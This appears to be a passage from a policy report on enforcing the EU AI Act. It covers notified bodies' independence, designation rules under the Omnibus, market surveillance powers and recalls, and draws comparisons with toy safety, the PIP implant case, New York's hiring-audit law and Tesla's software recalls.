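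The Commission considered a similar question for toys in its 2023 assessment, when it looked at raising the share of new toys with third-party assessment from 3% to about 20%. An assessment by a notified body costs around €4,500 per model, compared with €4,000 for self-declaration, so the change would have cost about €7.8 million a year, or roughly 0.1% of the EU toy industry's turnover. The delay was a more serious objection, since manufacturers expected to wait another four to six months before they could sell a new toy.

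The main argument against requiring more third-party assessment was that it would barely have reduced the number of dangerous toys. Manufacturers that already obeyed the law would have paid for the extra assessment, while rogue traders would have ignored it, as they ignore the existing rules. The Commission preferred a digital product passport that customs computers can check automatically for every imported toy. In the public consultation, however, 23 of 31 public authorities supported more third-party assessment. Public authorities are responsible for finding dangerous toys once they are on sale.

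The argument about rogue traders is weaker for hiring tools and credit scores, because their buyers are mostly employers and banks, which can ask for a certificate and would notice if the seller vanished. The more likely problem is that a well-meaning vendor tests the wrong thing or convinces itself that a 12-point gap is fine. An outside assessor can catch both mistakes. The argument about delay, however, is stronger for AI than for toys, because a toy stays the same for years, while a hiring vendor might need to replace its language model twice before a notified body had finished assessing the original version.

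The vendor knows its own program best, and an outside assessor can't settle what is good enough without a pass mark in the law or the standards. Unlike any single vendor, though, an assessor who has examined 50 hiring tools knows what gap between age groups is normal and which tests other vendors run.

The evidence shows that a CE mark based on self-declaration means little when the seller doesn't fear inspection. This is a reason to inspect more, but a rather weak reason to send every AI system to a notified body. The evidence does not show how much safer outside assessment makes toys or any other product in this comparison. A better candidate is to require outside assessment only for uses where mistakes do serious harm and the people affected can't see them.

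Article 43(6) of the Act allows the Commission to extend Annex VII, "or parts thereof", to the other listed uses without a new law. For example, it could require an outside review of the test results for hiring and credit systems and leave the rest to the provider. Random checks like those in Module A2 would be even cheaper, but might require an amendment. Before extending Annex VII, the Commission must consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. It can't learn much about how well internal control works until providers start declaring systems in large numbers. Even then, inspecting suspicious systems would produce the same kind of figure as the 43% for toys. To find out how often self-declared systems fail overall, authorities would have to inspect some of them at random.

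## The competence and independence of notified bodies

While the standards for face recognition remain incomplete, a company that sells the software has to hire a notified body. The company chooses the body and pays its fee. A body that refuses a certificate may lose a customer, but if it approves a poor system, most of the harm falls on the people the system misidentifies. The assessment is useful only if the body can find faults and has good reason to report them.

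### How a certifier gains and loses its status

A certifier usually begins with accreditation. Jacobs and colleagues explain that each member state has a single national accreditation body, a non-profit public authority, which examines whether certifiers are competent for a given kind of work. For assessments under Annex VII, the accreditation bodies' European association prefers EN ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for organisations that certify products. An auditor who met only the separate standard for auditing management systems could tell whether a face-recognition company follows its own procedures, but might be unable to judge the software.

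Accreditation is evidence of a certifier's competence, but the power to issue certificates under the Act comes from *designation* by a member state's notifying authority. The certifier applies with its accreditation certificate or other documentary evidence (Article 29, Springlex, 2024). If the authority is satisfied, it notifies the Commission and the other member states of the procedures and types of AI system the certifier may handle (*Article 30 Notification procedure*, Springlex, 2024). They have two weeks to object if the certifier applied with an accreditation certificate, and two months if it relied on other evidence. If nobody objects, the certifier can start work as a notified body.

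Article 31 of the AI Act, as amended and reproduced by the Commission's AI Act Service Desk, requires a notified body to be independent of the provider, the provider's competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system it assesses. The body's managers and assessors may not help to design, develop or market high-risk AI, and the body may not sell consultancy that could conflict with its judgement. It must always have enough staff who know the relevant types of AI, the data and the Act's requirements. It may hire outside experts, but its own staff must be able to evaluate their work.

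Article 31 bars engineers who are currently building high-risk systems from working as assessors, but sets no waiting period for an engineer who left a developer last month. It also sets requirements for staff and procedures but not for results, so a notified body does not have to show, for example, how many deliberately planted faults its assessors can find in a system.

After designation, the body must tell its authority which certificates it issues, refuses and withdraws, according to Springlex's *Article 45 Information obligations of notified bodies* (2024). If the authority has reason to think the body no longer meets the requirements, it must investigate and hear the body's side. It can then restrict, suspend or withdraw the designation. The Commission can also investigate, and it may withdraw the designation if the member state fails to act, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article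 37*. This power is useful because a provider with a certificate from the most lenient member state can sell in the other 26.

Withdrawing a notified body's designation also affects its customers. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 36*, properly issued certificates stay valid for nine months only if the authority in the provider's country confirms that the systems pose no risk, and another notified body takes immediate responsibility for them and completes its own assessment within 12 months. The authority can extend the nine months by three months at a time, up to a year in total. If only two or three bodies can assess face recognition, there may be no other body to take over, and honest companies could lose their certificates because of their certifier's failings. An authority would probably hesitate to withdraw a designation when certifiers are that scarce, which would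 weaken supervision.

### The first certifiers

Two large testing companies announced in 2026 that the Dutch accreditation council had accredited them for biometric AI. DEKRA, a German company, describes itself as the first laboratory accredited under the Act. BSI (2026), the British standards and certification group, reported in March a temporary accreditation that covers remote biometric identification, emotion recognition and the sorting of people by physical or behavioural traits.

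BSI did not announce a designation, and accreditation alone would not let either company certify a product under the Act. The Commission lists designated bodies by law and by country in NANDO, a public register, so a provider should check it before signing a contract.

BSI's announcement also advertises a service that tests algorithms and datasets. Testing gives assessors experience they need, and it isn't necessarily consultancy. But a company that buys tests and then a certificate from the same body is a more valuable customer to lose. Notifying authorities will have to decide how much of this testing the ban on conflicting activities allows.

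Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* reports that some member states were late in appointing the authorities that designate certifiers for AI in medical devices, which held up certifiers there.

### The shortcut for existing product certifiers

The AI Omnibus (Official Journal of the European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026) is meant to increase the number of designated certifiers. A certifier seeking designation under both the AI Act and a product law can now submit one application and undergo one combined assessment, provided the product law has such a procedure. A certifier already designated under several product laws applies only once, and its AI designation then covers all of them. By default, it continues to deal with the same authority.

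A notified body's designation is limited to particular kinds of AI, which a new annex lists by code. To assess a surgical robot that interprets camera images, a body would need the code for medical devices and probably the one for systems that process images and video. Systems built on generative AI have their own code, and agents come under "emerging" technologies. The codes should stop an authority from treating a body qualified to assess X-ray software as competent to assess a language model.

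Under Article 43(3), as amended by the Omnibus, a body notified under a product law but not yet designated under the AI Act may assess AI in products covered by that law if its existing notification included an assessment of its independence, integrity and expertise against the relevant parts of Article 31. The 2024 Act contained much the same permission without a time limit. The Omnibus requires these bodies to apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, 18 months after the amendment took effect.

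Certifiers of medical devices had wanted to use this route. Team-NB's *European Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) proposed adding the AI Act's requirements to the software codes in the certifiers' existing designations, which the association called efficient. Team-NB represents the firms that would benefit, but they do already assess medical software. Their existing designations are weaker evidence of AI expertise, since an authority that examined a certifier in 2020 is unlikely to have asked about training data or bias.

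The timetable could also interrupt assessments. The requirements for AI in products begin to apply on 2 August 2028, six months after the deadline for applications, and the Omnibus is inconsistent about who may carry out assessments in between. Recital 18 describes a power that lasts "for 18 months from 27 July 2026". If that is right, the power would expire half a year before the requirements apply, and a body still waiting for its designation would have to stop assessing AI just when manufacturers most need certificates.

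Article 43(3) sets a deadline for applying but no end date for the power, which suggests that a body that has applied in time may continue while it waits. This is the better reading, because the EU's Court of Justice does not allow a recital to override the binding text. But the article does not specify how long the body may continue or what happens if its application fails. The new annex of codes also limits conformity assessments to bodies designated under the AI Act, which supports the stricter view.

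If a maker of surgical robots signs a contract in spring 2027 to be ready for August 2028, the work will probably begin under the transitional arrangement and end after January 2028. The maker should ask whether the notified body already has an AI designation or only intends to apply for one. The Commission could remove the doubt with a sentence of guidance, and should do so before manufacturers choose their notified bodies. Otherwise, manufacturers that have already faced the backlog in medical devices may have to start again with another body in 2028.

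### When a factory chooses its own inspector

The best evidence on what happens when firms choose and pay their own assessors comes from a pollution experiment in Gujarat, India. Factories there with a high potential to pollute had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to test another arrangement. They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to the new system for two years and left the others under the old one.

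Under the new system, auditors were randomly assigned to plants instead of being chosen by them. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover proper measurements. Engineers then repeated the auditors' readings at a random sample of plants. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how accurate they had been.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, a form of air pollution. The researchers' own measurements put the figure at 59%. Suspiciously many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant. The more honest reporting led plants to pollute less, though the average fall was modest, at 0.21 standard deviations.

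The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show how much random assignment would achieve without the back-checks. European certifiers also have more to lose than a small audit firm in Gujarat, since a scandal could end their designation and damage their reputation. On the other hand, the Indian auditors had to write down a false number. Someone assessing a hiring tool can please the customer without lying, by accepting a generous threshold or a test the tool happens to do well on, and may not even notice the bias.

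### What the breast-implant case left unsettled

In Europe's best-known certification failure, the French manufacturer PIP filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the gel described in its documents. Hundreds of thousands of women worldwide received them. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had approved PIP's quality system, though no bribe was proven. Between 1998 and 2008 it visited PIP eight times, always with advance notice, but never inspected the business records or had the implants examined. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010.

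Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sued the certifier, arguing that the invoices and delivery notes would have shown that PIP was not using the approved silicone. In *Schmitt* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that the device directive of the time imposed no general duty on notified bodies to make unannounced visits, examine products or read business records. But once there is evidence that a device may not comply, the body must take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The Court added that notified bodies are there to protect patients, but it left the conditions for compensation to national law.

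Germany's Federal Court of Justice then rejected Schmitt's claim. In 2021 a Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in a case other women had brought. Courts could therefore reach different conclusions about much the same audits, depending on the country and the evidence before them, and patients waited more than a decade for the rulings.

*Schmitt* describes a minimum under an old law, which legislators have since raised for medical devices. The current regulation requires an unannounced audit at least once every five years, with tests on samples. Annex VII of the AI Act requires periodic audits but does not say that any must be unannounced. Unannounced audits would be useful for software too, because a dishonest developer would only need to connect auditors to a different version of the model. That would be easier than hiding barrels of the wrong silicone, as PIP had to do.

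### Which remedies would work for AI

Random assignment requires at least two notified bodies that can do the same job. Even with only two, it would help, because neither could win the next contract by being lenient in this one. But the designation codes divide the field into narrow specialities, and some may have only one qualified body. That body has less need to please its customers, since they can't go elsewhere. The EU wants many more notified bodies to avoid delays, but as they begin to compete for customers, the pressure to be lenient will grow unless someone other than the customer assigns the work.

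When a system under the AI Office's supervision needs third-party assessment, the Commission, not the provider, chooses a notified body to do the work on its behalf. The Commission can withdraw the task immediately if the body does it badly. This gives the EU part of the Gujarat design, though the choice need not be random and the provider still pays the body directly rather than through a common fund. In practice the rule will affect only a few systems, mostly biometric ones that are built into very large online platforms or come from companies that also develop the underlying model.

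A common fund would be easier to extend. Providers could pay a standard fee into it when they apply, and the fund could pay the assessor whatever the verdict. This works even with only one assessor and doesn't require agreement on how to measure bias. However, providers would still choose their assessor, so they could go to a more lenient body next time.

Back-checks transfer well to anything an assessor can measure. If a notified body reports that a face-recognition system wrongly matches 12 of 10,000 pairs of photographs, a second laboratory can run the same pairs and should get almost the same result. The provider would have to keep a copy of the version the body assessed so that the laboratory could test the same software. Back-checks are much less decisive on whether human oversight is "effective", because two competent assessors could honestly disagree. For such questions, an authority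 could send several notified bodies the same file with a serious fault hidden in it. It would be hard to defend a body as competent if it repeatedly missed such faults, even if its procedures looked good.

Liability gives a certifier a reason to be careful even when nobody repeats its tests, and Article 31 requires insurance so that victims can collect damages. But someone wrongly flagged by a camera or rejected for a job may never learn that software was at fault, and would also have to prove that a better assessment would have prevented the mistake. A catastrophic failure of a frontier model could cause far more damage than any certifier's insurance would cover, and once the damages are enough to bankrupt the certifier, any further liability gives it no more reason to be careful. Liability is therefore most useful for harms that are visible and of moderate size.

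None of these measures increases the number of people who can evaluate advanced models. Many people with that skill work for the developers or used to, and developers can usually pay more than a certifier. A regulator that lacks experts may be tempted to rely on the manufacturer's, as American aviation authorities did with Boeing's 737 MAX. A strict ban on hiring former employees of developers would remove the obvious conflict of interest, but it would also exclude much of the available expertise. A more practical rule would bar new recruits from assessing their former employer's systems for a couple of years and require them to disclose any shares they still hold.

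AI could relieve some of the shortage. RAPS's *AI for conformity assessments* describes a conference panel on how notified bodies and device manufacturers are already using AI. Software that compares a technical file with the requirements could save an assessor weeks of reading. But an assessor who relies on a developer's model to review that developer's own products has a new dependence to disclose, and would do better to use a competitor's model.

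### Auditors for frontier developers

No notified body assesses frontier models under the AI Act, so proposals for auditing their developers can avoid some of the system's weaknesses. The most detailed is *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) by Miles Brundage and colleagues. Brundage used to lead policy research at OpenAI and now runs AVERI, an institute that promotes independent audits. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that outside auditors verify developers' claims about safety and security, using secure access to non-public information. It grades audits by four "AI Assurance Levels", from examinations of a system over a limited period to continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. PIP's certifier would have been near the bottom of that scale, because it relied on the company to show it the right evidence.

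*Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Homewood et al., 2025) suggests a narrower task for reviewers, which is to check whether an AI company follows its own safety framework. Most leading developers have published one, setting out which dangers they will test for and what they will do if they find them. The framework gives the reviewer a more definite standard than an assessor has when judging whether a system's accuracy is "appropriate". But the company wrote the framework and can rewrite it, so a good review would show only that the company kept its promises, which may be weak.

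What an auditor can find depends heavily on access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock et al., 2026) distinguishes three levels of access.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: the evaluator sends inputs and sees outputs | Minimal |
| AL2 | Grey-box: the evaluator also gets partial access beyond ordinary outputs | Substantial |
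| AL3 | White-box: the evaluator can examine the model's internal workings | Comprehensive |

Charnock and colleagues rightly treat time separately from the level of access, because full access for three days may be less useful than ordinary access for two months. More access makes an evaluator less likely to miss a dangerous capability, but it also creates more opportunities for a leak, and the weights of a frontier model would be valuable to a thief. They think technical safeguards and practices from other industries can probably contain that risk. For instance, an evaluator could work on the developer's premises and take away only the results.

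On paper, the notified body that assesses a face-recognition system has stronger rights than many evaluators of frontier models. Under Annex VII, it can run its own tests and, where relevant, see the training and test data. If other means are not enough, it can demand access to the model, including its parameters. A private evaluator of a frontier model usually gets only what the developer agrees to give.

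That dependence is a conflict of interest even when the evaluator is unpaid. An evaluator that publishes an embarrassing report may lose the chance to test the next model, which could hurt a small research group more than losing a payment. Guaranteed access would therefore improve evaluators' independence as much as their competence.

California's Senate Bill 813, introduced in 2025, shows how a proposal can increase the pressure on certifiers to be lenient. It would have had the state designate private organisations to certify AI developers, and certified developers would have gained some protection in lawsuits over harm. This is close to the notified-body model, but the customer gets a larger reward. If developers may choose among several certifiers, and a certificate can save them a great deal in court, they will favour the most lenient one. The protection was meant to attract developers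 to a voluntary scheme, and it might well do so. It would be safer if the state assigned the certifier, and if the protection lapsed whenever a back-check contradicted the certificate.

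## Finding and removing non-compliant systems after sale

Most hiring tools will reach employers without any outside assessment, so somebody has to find the faulty ones while employers are already using them. The AI Act gives part of this work to the provider, which must collect data on how its system performs and check that it still meets the requirements (*post-market monitoring*). A public authority carries out *market surveillance*, which means it checks products and can order them off the market. The provider will usually see a problem first but may prefer not to look for it, while the authority has no such reluctance but starts out knowing almost nothing about the product.

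The authority relies partly on the provider's monitoring plan, which is part of the technical file. The 2024 Act required the Commission to write a binding template for these plans. The Omnibus replaced it with guidance and a voluntary template, so that providers can adapt the plan to their own organisation. This saves providers some work, but inspectors will find it harder to compare plans from different providers.

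### What an inspector may do

The EU's 2019 market surveillance regulation (EUR-Lex version, 2024) lists the minimum powers every authority must have. The AI Act adds powers suited to software.

| Power | With a toy train | With a hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| Demand documents | Technical file and test reports | Technical file, plus the data used for training and testing |
| Take samples | Buy the train under a cover identity and take it apart | Open an account under a cover identity and submit invented CVs |
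| Inspect | Enter the factory or warehouse unannounced | Enter the vendor's offices, or inspect remotely |
| Order a correction | Change the paint | Retrain the model or remove a feature |
| Order a withdrawal | Stop shops selling the remaining stock | Stop new customers from getting the tool |
| Order a recall | Get trains back from people's homes | Disable the tool for existing customers |

The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* also mentions access to source code, which Article 74 allows only if the authority needs the code to assess a high-risk system and documents and tests have proved insufficient. This restriction probably doesn't hinder inspectors much. They could learn hardly anything from a language model's code about whether it marks down older applicants, because that depends on what the model learned in training.

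Enforcement is harder when the provider is outside the EU. The Act applies to providers wherever they are established, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows, but inspectors can enter premises only in the EU. A foreign provider of a high-risk system must appoint a representative in the EU, who has to keep the documents available. If the provider ignores an order, the authority can still turn to the employers that use the tool, since they are within its reach and have their own duties.

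Authorities will also receive incident reports. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health and breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights. The deadline is between two and 15 days, depending on the severity and type of incident, according to the law firm Jones Walker. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) lists early detection of risks as one aim. Reporting should work when a surgical robot injures a patient. But a hiring vendor can't report discrimination it hasn't noticed, and a vendor that monitors badly will have fewer incidents to report.

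The reporting duty has little practical effect yet, because the rules that define high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027 for the listed uses. For now, authorities can act mainly on the bans and the transparency duties. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that member states compared their experience with market surveillance and prohibited practices at a meeting in Brussels on 18 November.

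### From suspicion to recall

Suppose the Dutch market surveillance authority receives complaints in 2028 that a new hiring tool marks down older applicants. It first has to evaluate the tool against the Act's requirements. Because the complaints concern discrimination, it must also inform and cooperate with the national equality body. Under the Omnibus, that body requests the vendor's documents through the authority, which must obtain them from the vendor if necessary.

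If the tool fails, the authority orders the vendor to correct, withdraw or recall it. The vendor normally gets at least ten working days to respond before the authority issues the order, and then at most 15 working days to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 79*. Fifteen working days is plenty of time to add a missing label but very little to retrain a model and test it properly. Many vendors would probably switch off the disputed feature first and repair it later. The vendor must correct every copy it has supplied in the EU, not only those in the Netherlands.

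If the vendor does nothing, the authority can ban or recall the tool in the Netherlands and notify the Commission and the other member states. This begins the *safeguard procedure*, which prevents a country from closing its market without good reason. The others have three months to object, or 30 days if the case concerns a banned practice. If nobody objects, the measure counts as justified, and every other authority must restrict the tool too. If somebody objects, the Commission decides within six months, or 60 days for a banned practice. As under the 1985 rules, the authority must also indicate whether flaws in a harmonised standard caused the problem.

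The Act's preamble (reproduced in Springlex, 2024) limits the procedure to high-risk systems, banned systems and those that break the transparency rules. A vendor might therefore try to avoid it by declaring that its tool isn't high-risk. Article 80 lets an authority check that claim and overrule it. Authorities can do much less about tools exempt because of their age, so inspectors will have to start many investigations by finding out when the vendor sold the first copy.

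A national authority has to ask the AI Office to act on systems the Office supervises, and may wait up to four months to hear whether it will. The Office can end a case by making the firm's promises legally binding. If a firm obstructs an inspection or ignores an order, the Office can charge it up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for every day of delay.

### The record with physical goods

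National authorities sent 4,671 alerts about dangerous products through Safety Gate in 2025, a record and more than twice the number in 2022 (European Commission, *Commission's 2025 Safety Gate Report shows increased action against dangerous products*, 2026). Authorities also reported 5,794 follow-up actions, such as recalls and border stops, 35% more than in 2024. Alerts in one country therefore seem to lead to action in others more often than before.

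The number of alerts rises when there are more dangerous products, but also when inspectors look harder or the rules get easier to check. Cosmetics accounted for 36% of the alerts, and almost eight in ten of those concerned the same banned fragrance. That one chemical therefore accounted for more than a quarter of all alerts, and inspectors can often find it by reading the list of ingredients. A few rules in the AI Act are as easy to check, such as the duty to register a high-risk system, but the rules on accuracy and bias are harder.

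Dangerous products can stay on sale even after authorities identify them. In 2025 the Commission's web crawler scanned over 1.6 million websites and found more than 20,800 offers of products already listed in Safety Gate. Parcels sent directly to consumers are even harder to control. The Commission counted about 4.6 billion low-value parcels entering the EU in 2024, or some 12 million a day, and customs officers can open only a tiny share of them.

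Authorities also run joint checks, which vary in depth. In the 2026 sweep described by The Brussels Times, they checked listings on 35 online marketplaces for missing information but did not test the products. In the 2021 inspection of plastic toys, which had an 84% failure rate, they tested only one kind of toy from one sales channel.

Failure rates from such selective checks can differ greatly from the rate in the whole market. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 hiring tools on the market break the rules. An authority follows up complaints about 50 tools and finds that 20 fail, so it publishes a failure rate of 40%, although the true rate is 10%. If it chooses which tools to check better the next year and 30 of 50 fail, the published rate rises to 60% without any change in the market. To estimate the true rate, the authority would have to pick tools at random. If it tested 100 and 10 failed, the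 true rate would probably be between 5% and 18%. But it would have needed twice as many inspections to find half as many faulty tools, which is why few authorities test at random.

The Commission plans to strengthen market surveillance through the European Product Act. In June, the European Parliamentary Research Service was still setting out the main choices for members of parliament. The proposals on the New Legislative Framework and market surveillance were expected in the third quarter of 2026 (European Parliament, 2026), and Euronews described a draft on 10 September. Parliament and the Council must still agree on any proposal, and authorities will then need time to prepare, so inspectors will probably start checking hiring tools in December 2027 with the powers they have now.

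### Why faults in AI are harder to see

A rejected applicant sees only her own result, so she can't tell that a hiring tool ranked nearly everyone over 50 in the bottom half. The employer sees the whole list but never learns how well the rejected applicants would have done the job. Someone with records from many employers could find the pattern, provided the records include applicants' ages.

Tools built on language models are also less consistent than a toy. The same CV may get a different score if the recruiter words the instructions differently, or even if she runs the same instructions twice. Rare faults are especially hard to catch. Suppose a chatbot has a million conversations a day and gives dangerous medical advice in one of every 1,000, or about 1,000 times a day. An inspector who tries 100 conversations has a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong, and would need to try about 3,000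 to have a 95% chance of catching the fault.

A provider could also make its system behave better for inspectors. Volkswagen did this with diesel cars, using software that fully switched on the emission controls only when it detected a laboratory test. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring emissions on the road. A software vendor could just as easily give a known inspector a different model, so buying access under a cover identity is more important for AI than for toys.

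### What makes software easier to check

Inspectors can, however, run far more tests on software than on physical products. To test the hiring tool for age bias, the Dutch authority could write 2,000 pairs of CVs that differ only in age and year of graduation. If the tool shortlists 30% of the younger versions and 24% of the older ones, the gap is much too large to be chance. With only 100 pairs, chance could easily explain it. Running 4,000 CVs takes little time and uses up no samples, whereas testing 4,000 toy trains would cost far more. The result would apply only to the version and settings tested, and an employer may have chosen others.

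Logs can show which version of a system ranked an applicant and what information it used. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems must generally keep these logs for at least six months. That may be too short for someone who learns only a year later that others had the same experience, though the AI Office can order firms under its supervision to keep their data. A recruitment agent also works through other companies' software, as Nannini and colleagues show, so an inspector might need records from several firms to reconstruct one rejection.

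The public register may prove the most useful of these aids. No authority has a list of every toy on sale in the EU, but providers will have to register high-risk AI systems for most of the listed uses, so authorities can draw a random sample from the register. Its main gap is older tools that don't have to comply. A provider that considers its tool exempt from the high-risk rules must still register it, but the Omnibus removed the requirement to include a summary of the provider's reasons and the countries where it sells the tool. Inspectors can still ask for the full reasoning, but researchers and job applicants can no longer read the summary.

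Some deployers will also have to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before using it, and notify the authority of the results. The duty applies from 2 December 2027, and Uuk reports that the Commission is collecting comments on a template. Inspectors will learn from these notifications which public bodies, banks and insurers use such systems, but most private employers are exempt.

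### New York's hiring law as a test

New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which regulates hiring algorithms, since July 2023. It covers employers whose software makes or substantially assists hiring or promotion decisions. They must have an independent auditor test the software for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and notify applicants. The audit compares selection rates by sex, race and ethnicity. If the tool selects 40% of the men and 30% of the women, the women's *impact ratio* is 0.75. American employers generally try to stay above 0.8, a rule of thumb in discrimination cases. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a much lower ratio and still comply with it.

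For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students posing as job seekers searched for the bias audits and notices that New York City's Local Law 144 requires from employers who use automated hiring tools. Among 391 employers, they found 18 audits (5%) and 13 notices (3%). The other employers may not have broken the law. Some may not use such software, and others may have sent the notice by email. Many could also have decided that the law didn't apply to them, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use the same tool in slightly different ways, and only one of them needs an audit. The study coined the term "null compliance" for cases like these, where an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is violating the law or exempt from it.

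The few published audits are also a poor guide to how fair the tools are. Nearly all reported impact ratios above 0.8, but employers with worse results had good reason not to publish them. *Null Compliance* puts the theoretical maximum fine at $547,500 a year, while a discrimination lawsuit based on a published audit could cost much more, so a lawyer might well advise a client with a bad audit to withhold it and risk the fine.

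The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the responsible city agency's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the agency. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* adds that the hotline told one test caller to complain to the employer. Since the agency relied mainly on complaints, the small number it received was weak evidence that employers were complying.

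The agency had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving issues such as the auditor's independence, the data and how companies posted the results. These were the easy cases, because researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had already identified the companies as having published audits. Employers that had published nothing were not in the sample. The agency did not use its workbook for such reviews or consult the city's technology office, though it could have done both.

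In its reply, the agency said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and cited limited resources. It fully accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations, including better handling of complaints and more technical help. But it declined to look for violations that no one had complained about, or to study why it received so few complaints. *Null Compliance* had argued that the law gave the agency no power to investigate proactively, but the Comptroller concluded that the agency had this power and rarely used it.

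The EU's rules avoid some of these weaknesses. Most duties fall on the provider, which knows how the tool works, and authorities clearly have the power to investigate on their own initiative. But a provider still decides for itself at first whether it is exempt, and EU authorities, like New York's, expect complaints to be essential. The New York experience suggests that an authority should take two inexpensive precautions: make test calls to its own complaints service, and have a second team repeat a sample of its reviews.

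### When a recall is a software update

In the United States, car makers certify that their own cars meet safety standards set by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and no official approves a car before sale. The agency tests some cars afterwards and collects complaints and crash reports. A maker must recall cars that break a standard or have a defect that creates an unreasonable safety risk, even if no standard covers the defect. This second ground for recall is valuable for software, where standards are often late. Article 82 of the AI Act similarly lets an authority require action on a high-risk system that meets every requirement but still endangers people.

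In 2022 Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars because its experimental driving software let them roll slowly through stop signs. It sent an update that disabled the feature. A less straightforward recall in December 2023 covered more than two million cars with Autosteer, which steers the car within its lane while the driver supervises. NHTSA was concerned that the system did too little to keep drivers attentive. Tesla disagreed with the agency's analysis but agreed to send an update with more prominent warnings and additional checks. Drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention could lose access to Autosteer.

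The update could reach nearly all the cars quickly because owners didn't have to take them to a garage. But in April 2024, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate. Cars had crashed after receiving the update, and the agency's first tests of updated cars had raised concerns. Part of the remedy took effect only if the owner opted in, and drivers could easily reverse it. In the investigation that led to the recall, NHTSA had found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse of the system apparently played a role.

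The share of cars repaired is a reasonable measure of a recall's success, because a new airbag normally solves the problem. A software update may reach nearly every copy without fixing the fault. The Dutch authority should therefore rerun its 2,000 pairs of CVs after the hiring vendor's update, preferably with some new pairs in case the vendor has adjusted the tool to the old test. It should also check for new faults, since retraining a model to treat older applicants better could worsen its results for another group.

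### Recalling a model that people have downloaded

The AI Act defines a recall as getting a system back, taking it out of service or disabling it. A vendor that runs the system on its own servers can disable it within minutes. But some developers publish their model's *weights*, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone can download the model and run it on their own computers. The developer cannot switch off or update those copies.

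In August 2024, Runway removed its copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image generator, from the Hugging Face platform, but users soon made the model available there again. No authority had ordered the removal, but an order addressed to Runway would have had the same limited effect. Under the 2019 regulation, an authority could also have acted against the other copies online. If a product poses a serious risk and nothing else works, the authority can require a website to remove content about it, and can have access to the site restricted if it refuses. This would make the model harder to find, but anyone who already had the file could still keep and share it.

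A recall can still work when a business uses the model. A vendor that builds a hiring tool on downloaded weights is the provider of that tool, and an authority can order the vendor to disable it even though the model remains in circulation. Many of the people the Act is meant to protect encounter AI this way, through an employer, a bank or a hospital. The authority can do far less about someone who runs the model at home because he wants the harmful output. He has no reason to install a safer version, and if he installed one, he might be able to remove its safeguards by training it further.

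Legislators faced this problem when they banned AI that produces sexual images without consent. In recital 12 of the Omnibus, they expect providers to correct misuse that people observe or report, but only through measures that are reasonable given the system and how the provider released it, with "open-source releases" as an example. This limit makes sense because a developer can't repair copies it can't reach, but it leaves a developer that has given up control of its model with less to do after release than one that kept it. The safeguards built in before release should therefore have to be stronger. The recital partly provides for this by requiring safeguards to withstand foreseeable attempts to get around them "without significant technical modification". That requirement probably doesn't cover retraining the model to remove them. If a model's misuse could cause a catastrophe, an authority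 would have to intervene before the developer publishes the weights.

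## The capacity of national regulators

The Dutch authority in the hiring example needs little computing time to run 2,000 pairs of CVs. But as of June 2026, Dutch law had not yet given any authority the job. A draft law published in April would divide it among ten regulators, according to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks how each country is applying the AI Act.

Before an authority can run such a test, a law has to appoint it, and it needs money for staff, some staff who understand AI, and access to the system and its data. A government can announce an appointment long before the rest is in place, so the number of appointed authorities is a fairly poor guide to whether any of them can inspect a hiring tool.

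### Appointments

Each member state had until 2 August 2025 to appoint at least one market surveillance authority and one notifying authority. *Who Oversees AI in the EU* (Pinto, 2025) found that some states had not formally done so a week before the deadline. The institute's records suggest that at most six of the 27 states met the deadline. By June 2026 only nine had appointed both, and the laws of three of them (Finland, Italy and Slovenia) took effect after the deadline.

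Marcelin counted eight of the 27 member states on the European Commission's list of national contact points in March 2026. Three of the eight entries carry a note that the national decision is still pending, while Denmark, Finland and Hungary are missing even though they had already adopted their rules. The list therefore partly reflects how quickly governments and the Commission handle notifications.

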